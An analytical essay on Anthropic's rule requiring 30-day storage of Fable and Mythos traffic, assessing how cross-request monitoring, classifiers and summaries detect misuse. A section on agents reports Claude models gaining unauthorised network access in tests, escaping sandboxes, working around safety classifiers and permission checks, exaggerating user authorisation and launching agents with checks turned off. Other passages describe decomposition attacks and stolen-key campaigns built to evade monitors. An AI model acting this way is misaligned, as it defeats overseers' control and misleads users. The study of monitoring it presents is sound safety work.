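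The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

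Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though it makes a very large one unlikely for models of that period. It is relevant to CB-1, because the participants had the basic background described in that threshold, but it is weak evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams. The models tested are also more than a year old. They fell short partly because they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may do this less. The trial gives good reason to doubt that high scores on written biology tests translate into laboratory success, but Mythos 5.2 could still help a novice more than these older models did.

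At the June launch, Anthropic said it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, as well as novices. It described a test in which Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect a virus used in gene therapy, and outperformed specialised software without specific training for the task. The test measured a capability in legitimate science. The use of that capability to build a weapon is a forecast, and Anthropic's launch post describes no observed attempt to build one with Claude.

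### Fraud, stolen credentials and distillation

Anthropic lists fraud among the "typical" forms of abuse it has seen. Fraud is a weak reason for a rule that covers only the strongest models, even though an agent could let one fraudster hold many convincing conversations at once, because writing a persuasive message does not require such a model. Anthropic's new classifiers for Fable 5 do not target fraud either. The nearest capability test in the system card concerns political-style influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough to reach Anthropic's second tier for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people.

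Stolen credentials are a better reason to monitor business customers in particular. A company's software identifies itself to the provider with a secret key, and anyone who obtains the key can send requests in the company's name. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. This is a reason to apply the rule even to a large bank that is unlikely to launch cyberattacks itself, because a thief could be using its account. Anthropic says these cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. It has not published how many there were, or how often it needed the text of the prompts to recognise them rather than other signs, such as a sudden jump in volume from an unfamiliar location.

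Distillation differs from the other fears because the responses themselves may be harmless. A developer collects many of Claude's responses and trains another model to imitate them. The copy might have much of the original's ability and none of its safeguards, so someone could later use it for the attacks that Fable blocks. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, but the later attacks are a forecast. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its product, whether or not the copies are dangerous.

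### Why one model comes in two forms

If the same request can be innocent or malicious, a provider can either refuse it from everyone or find out who is asking. Anthropic does both with a single model, which it offers to everyone as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos.

In Anthropic's current design for cybersecurity, a small detector examines the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate AI model then examines the flagged traffic and helps decide whether to block it. Users see a notice when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

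Blocking by subject inevitably catches legitimate work. At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Fable handed off most biology and chemistry questions, which made it a poor tool for biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology.

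Anthropic made its cybersecurity restrictions more specific with Fable 5.1. Any user may ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocks such searches in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers more often have only that version. Some defenders also need to examine compiled programs, and they must get special access to use the model for this.

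Mythos is meant for people like them. By November, organisations could apply for it through separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approval can be limited to one field. For example, the biology program Anthropic planned in June would lift the restrictions on biology and chemistry but keep those on hacking. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest fixes, so enterprise customers can benefit from the model without direct access to it.

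### Why Anthropic adds storage

Either form can still be misused, because Fable's classifiers may fail and a vetted Mythos customer may have a dishonest employee or have its key stolen. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It is supposed to detect them using stored text. According to the launch post, the data will help Anthropic defend against new jailbreaks and against attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's help page gives data extortion and espionage by governments as examples of such attacks.

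OpenAI also says that risks from more capable models often emerge over several interactions. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, made this point to reporters in August, according to Axios. But the two companies disagree about whether the provider must be able to read the text to find these risks.

Anthropic's other, less discussed reason for storing the data is to find and reduce false positives, the harmless requests its classifiers block by mistake. This would benefit customers, particularly biologists and security staff, but it is product improvement more than misuse detection. Anthropic promised at launch not to train new Claude models on the text, but that promise left open whether it could train its classifiers on it.

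### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In its September announcement, Anthropic named a second danger besides misuse, "autonomous misbehavior", in which an agent does something harmful that its user never asked for.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside tester had left an internet connection open by mistake, and the models had been told they had no internet access. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken several unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests, in which the model was allowed to go online. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

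Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the models convinced themselves that the systems they attacked were simulated, and that the models were willing to do damage to complete a narrow task. It also blames the design of the tests. The models in the Claude incidents ran without their cyber safeguards so that researchers could measure their full ability, which makes these cases a poor guide to how Fable behaves for a customer.

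Anthropic also monitored its own staff's ordinary use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. In a few cases, the model launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task.

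This danger extends the case for monitoring to customers with good intentions. Vetting a bank, or making it promise to obey the usage policy, does not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions while repairing the bank's code. The bank may also not notice, particularly if the agent misreports what it was allowed to do. Someone has to examine the agent's actions together, because one that looks reasonable alone may look different in light of those before it.

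The danger less clearly supports the 30-day rule. Anthropic introduced the rule seven weeks before it reported the July incidents, and its help page still gives misuse as the only reason for storage. Its first new safeguard after the incidents was a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test environment before the action runs, which does not require a month of stored text. But Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests for escapes it had missed, which it could not have done without those records. Anthropic reports that the companies it consulted already monitor their employees for insider threats and asked for help extending this monitoring to their AI agents.

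## Why keep the data instead of checking each request as it arrives?

Anthropic's classifiers score every request to a Fable model while the model is answering it, so a bank that wants nothing stored may reasonably ask why those checks are not enough. Anthropic replied in September that it cannot simply analyse each interaction separately and discard the data at once, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. OpenAI gives much the same reason for building Private Safety Processing (PSP). In steps, the argument is:

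1. Some serious misuse consists of many requests that each look ordinary.
2. A checker that keeps no record can judge only the request it is processing.
3. Such a checker will therefore miss some serious misuse.
4. To catch that misuse, a provider has to keep something from earlier requests and compare it with later ones.

Cross-request detection means looking for misuse across many requests taken together. Anthropic takes the further step from keeping some data to keeping the full text of every prompt and output for 30 days. That step might not be justified even if the other four are sound, because a provider could instead keep a count of flags, a summary, or a week of text.

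### What a checker without memory misses

OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave reporters an example, quoted by Axios, of someone who asks about the weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that each question looks like ordinary research when read separately. Together they might be part of a cyberattack, but they might equally come from a consultant the company has hired to test its defences, so connecting them gives a provider little more than a reason to look further.

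The separate conversations matter because a checker that stores nothing can still judge a single conversation as a whole, since each new message normally arrives with the earlier ones. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed within one session, while wrongly flagging about 5% of harmless sessions. In *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*, Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) studied this easier problem, where someone splits a harmful task into steps within one conversation. A provider could run such a monitor without storing anything after the conversation ends.

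Misuse spread over separate accounts is much harder to catch. Brown and colleagues built a test attack that split hacking exercises across accounts, and the ordinary monitor caught it a fifth as often as it caught earlier types of attack.

A year earlier, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar weakness in biology. The researchers collected 50 hard, dangerous questions that well-guarded models refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, and 45.3% when the researchers asked harmless-looking smaller questions and combined the answers. (The questions were multiple choice, so guessing explains some of the higher figure.) Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, barely distinguished these smaller questions from acceptable ones, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

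These results support the first three steps of the argument when someone splits a task across conversations or accounts. But researchers built the attacks, so the results don't show how often real customers attempt anything similar.

### How weak signs add up

A small calculation shows why keeping a record helps. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 10% of the requests in an attacker's campaign and 2% of ordinary requests. A single flag then raises the chance that an account is malicious about fivefold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20,000. A provider that suspended accounts on this evidence would suspend about 20,000 innocent customers for every attacker.

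Now suppose the provider has kept a record of 200 requests from one account, of which the classifier flagged 20. With *n* requests and *k* flags, the formula for updating the odds is:

odds after = odds before × (0.10 ÷ 0.02)^*k* × (0.90 ÷ 0.98)^(*n* − *k*)

Each flagged request multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 5. Each unflagged request multiplies them by about 0.918, because requests from ordinary accounts are slightly more likely to go unflagged. For 20 flagged and 180 unflagged requests, these factors multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 21 million. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of about 210 to 1 that the account is malicious.

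Even with the same poor classifier, a provider that keeps a record can notice that an account has collected 20 flags in 200 requests, when an ordinary account would collect about four.

### Why not keep only the flags?

The calculation uses two numbers and none of the customer's text. A provider could do it under zero data retention (ZDR), since classifier results can still be kept, as Anthropic does. If real misuse looked like the invented case, providers would have little reason to store prompts.

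Real traffic also includes people who trigger the classifier for legitimate reasons. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a legitimate security team, and the classifier flags 10% of its requests too. Then 100,000 accounts include one attacker and 100 security teams, all with about 20 flags in 200 requests. Only about 1 in 100 of these accounts is malicious, and counting flags for longer won't help tell them apart, because both groups have the same flag rate. Somebody has to look at what the requests were about, for example whether the team was testing its own employer's network or someone else's.

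The provider could reduce the number of suspicious accounts without using the text of requests by asking security teams to identify themselves, as Anthropic does for access to Mythos. If 90 of the 100 teams had registered, about 1 in 11 of the remaining suspicious accounts would be malicious. That would make human follow-up far more practical, although an attacker who stole a registered team's key would attract less suspicion than before.

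The formula also treats every flag as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates what 20 flags can prove. A developer who works on network code may trigger the classifier every day for the same harmless reason, and 20 of those flags may be little more evidence of misuse than one. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged whole groups of programming conversations because they touched on security or networking.

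Large accounts cause a different problem, because chance variation in the number of flags can hide misuse. Suppose a bank's developers send 100,000 requests in a month. The classifier would flag about 2,000 of them, and chance alone would often move that total by 40 or more. A thief who used one of the bank's keys to send the 200 requests from the earlier example would add only about 20 flags. Counting flags separately for each key would help, unless the thief used the same key as bank software that also sends many requests.

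Finally, an attacker may have more than one account. If the same campaign ran from 20 accounts, each with 10 requests and one flag, the likelihood ratio for each account would be about 2.3, and about one in six ordinary accounts with 10 requests would also have exactly one flag. A provider that knew the 20 accounts belonged together could multiply their ratios and get back to 21 million. But it would need a reason besides the flags to link them. Among 100,000 ordinary accounts with 10 requests each, roughly 17,000 would have one flag, and any 20 of those would produce the same combined ratio.

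A provider can link some accounts without keeping the text of prompts and responses. It still has billing and usage records under zero data retention (ZDR), so it may notice that several accounts share a payment card. When the accounts have nothing like that in common, similar content may be the only sign that one person or group is behind them.

Providers therefore need content, not just a tally of flags, to separate attackers from people with a legitimate reason and to link accounts. OpenAI seems to agree. Its new system also examines stored customer content, even though the company had a strong commercial reason to promise customers that it could manage with less.

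### How well do monitors with memory work?

In the 2025 study, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that followed one user at a time. A classifier scored each of the user's prompts, and the monitor kept the 30 most suspicious of up to 400. A language model then read those 30 together and judged whether the user was harmful.

How much this helped depended on the monitoring model. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a much smaller model that the researchers had already trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts also worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because a busy user's harmless prompts soon displaced the harmful ones. Even so, false positives rose considerably when harmful prompts made up only a small share of a user's traffic.

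The "harmless" prompts in the test came from a set of questions about hazardous subjects, so ordinary office work would probably be easier to clear. But the researchers made the test easier by assuming that the provider could trace all of a person's requests to one user, which it could not do for the campaign with 20 accounts.

The 2026 monitor addresses that case. It works in four stages:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the new request for suspicion.
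2. Software converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system assigns the request to a cluster of similar requests from any account.
4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to refuse the request.

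Most requests never reach the last stage, so the system added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It can therefore be used to stop an attack in progress, whereas a monthly search of stored logs could only discover the attack afterwards.

Brown and colleagues hid their hacking exercises in harmless traffic from coding agents and web assistants. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused something in 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, and each refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

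This improvement is modest, and it shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A provider's real traffic may contain far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. If the false positive rate stayed at 1.5%, the monitor would interrupt about 1,500 of every 100,000 harmless conversations, perhaps to find a single attacker. A provider could hardly ban customers on that basis, but it could use the result to decide which cases a person should examine. The reviewer would then need a record of the conversation.

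Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the system. The system was good at catching people who kept trying to get past a model's safeguards, because they reused similar wording across sessions and accounts. The testers also found ways to weaken the system, and Brown and colleagues conclude that memory helps with misuse spread over many accounts but does not solve it.

Neither study supports storing everything. The 2025 monitor needed 30 prompts per user, and the language model in the 2026 system reads only the most suspicious examples in a cluster. A provider could build something similar from a small, selected part of its customers' text. OpenAI's Safety Retention arrangement is closer to that than Anthropic's rule because it keeps only flagged content. However, it keeps too little to catch a campaign in which no single request is flagged.

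### Could summaries replace the text?

Anthropic has itself developed two systems that condense conversations before anyone looks for patterns.

After releasing a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer in October 2024, Anthropic built a system to monitor its use. A request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test or of a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. No classifier can distinguish the two from a single click. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic dealt with this. A model summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, are then combined into a report on the overall activity. The report grades any potential harm and cites the interactions that best illustrate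 it.

The model describes what happened instead of only giving a score, so it can report things its designers did not list. In one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not mention.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. These figures cover summaries of single interactions. The reports on overall use matter more for detecting misuse across requests, and Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no figure. They also tested a 2024 model, and current models probably summarise better.

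The other system, Clio, compares many users at once. A model identifies the topic of each conversation, software groups similar topics, and another model writes a title and short description for each group. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right category. Clio has helped Anthropic find networks of accounts whose conversations looked innocent individually. It costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so cost is not much of a reason to store raw text instead.

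Clio cannot find rare events, such as a single person planning something terrible, because it reports only patterns that occur in many conversations. Anthropic does not act on Clio's output automatically. When a group of conversations looks suspicious, authorised staff open the original conversations, just as reviewers in the desktop system read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. In both designs, reviewers use the summary to decide where to look and then read the original text to determine whether misuse occurred. A provider that kept only summaries would have to act on a model's description of what a customer did, or ask the customer for the original text.

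In 2024 Anthropic left trusted organisations with ZDR agreements out of its safety searches with Clio, accepting a gap in monitoring that it no longer accepts for Covered Models. The change fits its argument that stronger models justify stricter monitoring, but it also shows that Anthropic once thought a customer's trustworthiness was a good enough substitute for those searches.

Summaries can also be unsafe to keep. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations, to which they added carefully written ones. Clio's published-style summaries then revealed a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, even when the attackers knew only the person's age, gender and one symptom. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice but acknowledged the general risk. The attack would not work directly against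 a safety team's summaries, because outsiders never see them. But for safety work, Anthropic turns off some of the steps that remove private details, because it needs to trace results back to accounts. It also restricts access to the desktop summaries as tightly as to the original text, so it evidently considers them sensitive. A law firm that isn't allowed to let a vendor store a client's file might have the same problem with an accurate summary of it.

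### What else is the full text good for?

Stored text lets a provider detect a campaign as it happens and also search later for something it did not know to look for at the time. Suppose Anthropic discovers a new way around Fable's safeguards on the 20th of the month. With stored text, it can build a classifier for the method and find out who used it on the 5th. Saved scores from the old classifier would not help, because that classifier missed the method. Keeping only selected text may not help either, because the relevant requests looked harmless when they arrived. This is the strongest argument for keeping everything, though its strength depends on how often providers discover such methods late.

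Stored text also helps a provider investigate after it confirms that an account has attacked someone. The provider may want to learn what else the attacker obtained and which other accounts sent similar requests. Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions preserves some of this text even under ZDR, but not the unflagged requests before and after, which might be most of the evidence in a well-disguised campaign.

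The last use of stored data is to correct the classifiers' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flags with a separate model's assessment of the same conversations. They found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had missed translations of sexually explicit material. Finding such missed cases requires unflagged text, since the classifiers didn't flag them.

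But Tamkin and colleagues did this with consumer conversations and left out business customers. Anthropic can improve its classifiers on text it already stores, or on examples that customers choose to send. Business traffic is different enough that some errors will appear only there, but a sample from willing companies would probably reveal many of them. Improving classifiers is therefore a weak reason to make storage compulsory for every company.

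The table below compares the options.

| What the provider keeps | What this allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blocking a request or conversation that looks harmful by itself | Patterns across conversations |
| Classifier scores | Noticing that an account has unusually many flags | Telling attackers from security teams; linking accounts by content |
| Summaries | Comparing what many users are doing, and spotting harms nobody listed in advance | Details the summary left out; checking a suspicion against the original |
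| The most suspicious text | Reviewing a suspected case; linking accounts that send similar suspicious requests | Misuse that the classifier scored as harmless |
| All text | Searching again with a better classifier; tracing a case in full | Anything older than the storage period |

Each row gives the provider more power than the one above it and exposes more of the customer's work. The main reasons for keeping all text are searching it again and tracing, since the published results on live detection come from much less data.

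### Why 30 days?

Anthropic's September announcement says that effective detection requires storage for "a meaningful period of time". Axios quoted an Anthropic risk report from August that called the 30-day requirement essential for catching attacks that span several requests. Neither source explains why the period should be 30 days instead of 7 or 90, nor does the help page on the rule.

Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, made the most specific remark. He wrote in August that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack's *new anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. That is a good reason to keep text for a few days, but not obviously a reason to keep it for a month.

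In the earlier invented example, where the classifier flags 10% of a campaign's requests, it would take about 140 requests to bring the odds that an account is malicious to roughly even. A campaign sending 20 requests a day would reach that number in a week, one sending five a day in four weeks, and one sending three every two days in about three months. Keeping data for 30 days instead of 7 would therefore catch slower campaigns, and keeping it for 90 days would catch even slower ones.

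An agent, however, can send 140 requests in an afternoon, so the cyberattacks Anthropic worries about most, which involve long agent tasks, would often become apparent within days. A patient espionage group might work slowly enough to justify keeping the data for a month. Even after the text is deleted, Anthropic could still detect a slow campaign from classifier scores, which it can keep for years.

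Keeping material longer can also make detection worse. In early versions of the 2026 monitor, ambiguous examples stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false positives, so Brown and colleagues had to change how the system chose its evidence. A month of a large company's text contains more coincidences than a week of it. A provider could deal with this by storing text for 30 days while comparing only the last few days by default. Anthropic may do something similar in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which analyses "a rolling window of traffic", but its announcement does not give the window's length.

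A longer retention period makes it easier to trace misuse and to search old records again. If a company discovers after two months that someone used Claude to break into its network, a 30-day store holds nothing from the break-in except what Anthropic flagged at the time. Google's 90-day limit would work better for both purposes, and it applies to far less text because it covers only suspicious prompts.

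Anthropic most likely chose 30 days because that was already its ordinary limit for business customers. It could apply the same terms to ZDR customers without designing a new scheme. This is a sensible administrative choice that spares customers another set of rules, but it is not evidence that 30 days is the shortest period that works. In its developer documentation, Anthropic promises to delete retained data after the shortest practical time and says it aims to give customers control over how long it keeps data. For Covered Models, however, it requires 30 days, and the same page lists no shorter option.

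To test the choice, Anthropic could rerun its detection on the misuse cases it has confirmed since June, with only the last 7 days of text available, and publish how many it would have missed.

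## Does the record show that stored data helps catch misuse?

Anthropic has published nothing of that kind. Its reports on people it caught misusing Claude describe their activities in detail but seldom explain how Anthropic first noticed them. The reports are good evidence that stored text helps Anthropic investigate misuse, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic needs stored text to detect it.

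### The documented cases

Most of the cases come from two Anthropic documents, *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The second covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic described a state-linked espionage campaign separately in November 2025.

| Case | Model or tool | Known scale | How Anthropic first found it |
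|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (August 2025 report) | Claude Code | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Not disclosed |
| North Korean IT workers (August 2025 report) | Claude | "A large number" of accounts | Public reporting and privately shared intelligence |
| Chinese state-linked espionage (November 2025) | Claude Code | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | "Suspicious activity"; method not disclosed |
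| Russian espionage (September 2026 report) | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | More than 20 organisations targeted | Not disclosed |
| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (September 2026 report) | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Several companies breached, exposing the data of thousands of their customers | Not disclosed |
| Hacktivist on stolen keys (September 2026 report) | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Not disclosed |
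| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic (September 2026 report) | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station | A tip from outside researchers |

Anthropic caught all of these people without the 30-day rule, which does not apply to Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. It presumably still had records, because it stores text from consumers and from businesses on standard terms. It does not say whether any of the accounts had zero data retention (ZDR). Misuse under ZDR would also be less likely to appear in these reports, because Anthropic would have less chance of noticing it.

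In the 2025 extortion case, one criminal used Claude Code to break into networks, sort the stolen files and write ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The case as published only partly fits the description on Anthropic's help page, which cites data extortion as misuse that surfaces only across many requests. Scanning a company's network looks like a security tester's work, and the criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that presented it that way. But Claude also wrote ransom notes containing the victim's details, a deadline and a list of penalties, and a classifier should have been able to flag those from that one session. After banning the accounts, Anthropic began building a classifier for this kind of activity, along with a second detection method, so that its standard enforcement would catch similar cases. So at least part of the problem was what its detectors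 were built to detect, regardless of how much text they had.

The espionage campaign is closer to what Anthropic fears. In November 2025, the company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent out of context and told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. That investigation would have been very hard without stored text. Anthropic did not explain whether it first detected the activity in a single session or by comparing many.

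By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. The Russian group, for example, had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. In one intrusion, the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A classifier with no memory had a fair chance of flagging some of this work, because a request to disguise malicious software looks suspicious even on its own.

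Attackers also need continuity between sessions, and this can help a monitor that keeps no record. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions in files so that Claude could resume the campaign in each new session. If an attacker loads such a file at the start of a session, a monitor that reads only that session may see much of the campaign. An attacker who knew this could leave the file out, but would then have to manage the work by hand.

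### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

In other cases, little or nothing in the prompts and responses was harmful. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, in breach of international sanctions. According to Anthropic, 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and 26% was general programming. The work was fraudulent because of who was doing it and where the wages went. Anthropic learned of the accounts from public reporting, then found more through intelligence that other organisations shared privately. Without that outside information, storing every prompt for a month would have done little to expose them.

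The propaganda case in the Central African Republic also began outside Anthropic, with a tip about the network from researchers at INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic then reviewed the account's activity and found that a Russian-speaking user in Bangui had been writing pro-Russian material for a local radio station, as well as contracts requiring its staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. The stored text did not produce the first lead, but without it Anthropic would have had little to check the tip against.

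A French advertising agency's use of Claude is the clearest published example of a pattern visible only across requests. The agency produced at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake local news sites. Rewriting a news story is ordinary editing, but the agency had Claude rewrite the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. A reviewer would probably have to compare the requests to notice this. However, all the work came from a single account, and Anthropic's investigators connected the websites through their shared hosting, which they could examine without reading any prompts. Most of the articles also attracted almost no real readers.

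### Stolen business keys

The cases most relevant to business customers involve stolen API keys. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. Suspected affiliates of the group broke into several companies and found AI keys in the systems of the victims' software suppliers. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks. In that time, according to Anthropic, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also worked on a shop for stolen payment cards. The key gave them free computing and helped hide who they were, since their activity appeared under the owner's name.

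The three weeks could count for or against retention, depending on the customer's terms. If the key belonged to a customer whose text Anthropic stored, Anthropic had everything the 30-day rule would have given it and still did not stop the attacker for about three weeks. If the customer had ZDR, the delay is a good argument for the rule. The detail in Anthropic's account suggests the company had at least some of the text, but the account does not include the customer's terms or who noticed the theft.

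The case better supports the length of the retention period. If Anthropic discovered the theft at the end of the three weeks, 30-day retention would have kept records of all three weeks, while 7-day retention would have lost the first two. The key's owner would also want those records, to find out what the attackers had done with the key.

Another attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys, tested them and rotated requests among them so that the malicious traffic would blend in with the key owners' traffic. The hacktivist targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including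 people's political opinions, and built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name.

Brown and colleagues had to build their own distributed attacks for their research, but this case shows that at least one real attacker spread work across other people's accounts and hid it in their ordinary traffic. Counting flags for each key would work poorly against this method. Internet addresses might reveal such an attacker even without prompt data. Anthropic published addresses that the attackers used in both stolen-key cases, but did not say whether those addresses had helped it find the attackers.

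### The claim that some attacks were otherwise invisible

Anthropic makes its most direct claim about detection in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

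If that is right, Anthropic has already caught misuse that checking each request separately would have missed. The claim is plausible because it is consistent with the experiments on distributed attacks and the way the hacktivist worked.

It is hard to give the claim much more weight than that, because the summary gives no number beyond "several", describes none of the attacks, and does not specify what Anthropic compared. Looking across many requests might mean reading a month of prompts, or it might mean noticing that one key had collected an unusual number of flags, which Anthropic can do under ZDR. The attacks would support the 30-day rule only if Anthropic could not have found them from the classifier scores alone.

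### Why did almost no case involve Fable or Mythos?

Anthropic singled out Fable and Mythos-class models for compulsory data storage, but only one misuse case in its September 2026 report involved such a model, and that case was illicit distillation. In the report's section on cyberattacks, Anthropic writes that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic credits its safeguards, which it says greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Attackers also seem to want its strongest models, so a lack of interest probably does not explain the result. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys from an AI company's testing system and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

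However, this explanation supports the safeguards as a whole, and storage is only one of them. Anthropic launched Fable with both new classifiers and the 30-day rule, and it restricts Mythos to approved users. The classifiers may have stopped attackers before they left anything for a search of stored text to find. Storage may also have deterred some people, since a criminal who knows that Anthropic keeps everything sent to Fable could choose Opus instead. The published cases are not enough to separate these effects.

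A critic of the rule would argue from the same finding that, if the purpose is to catch real attackers, the rule covers the wrong models. Attackers stole government records and extorted companies using models that Anthropic lets ZDR customers use without storage. Someone who steals a ZDR customer's key can still use it to run Opus, and Anthropic will not store the unflagged text. Extending the rule to Opus would mean storing that text, but it would take ZDR away from many more customers.

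A few months without a known case are weak evidence that the safeguards work and equally weak evidence that Fable 5 is safe without storage. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and withdrew it temporarily three days later, so it was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Investigations also take time, and Anthropic chose the most "notable and novel" cases, which it says are not typical. The rule was in any case precautionary, since it took effect before any customer could have misused the models.

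Distillation attacks are the one exception, because comparing requests is clearly useful for catching them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful in its Risk Report if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to improve another model's performance on high-risk tasks. Nobody could recognise that from one request, but the number of requests and the links between accounts may reveal it without a month of everyone's stored prompts.

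### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The best evidence that stored text can be useful comes from a mistake Anthropic made. The company pays outside vendors to supply people who talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

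The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic therefore had no list of suspicious conversations to review when it discovered the problem, but it did have the transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people were deliberately testing the safeguards, which left 62 others.

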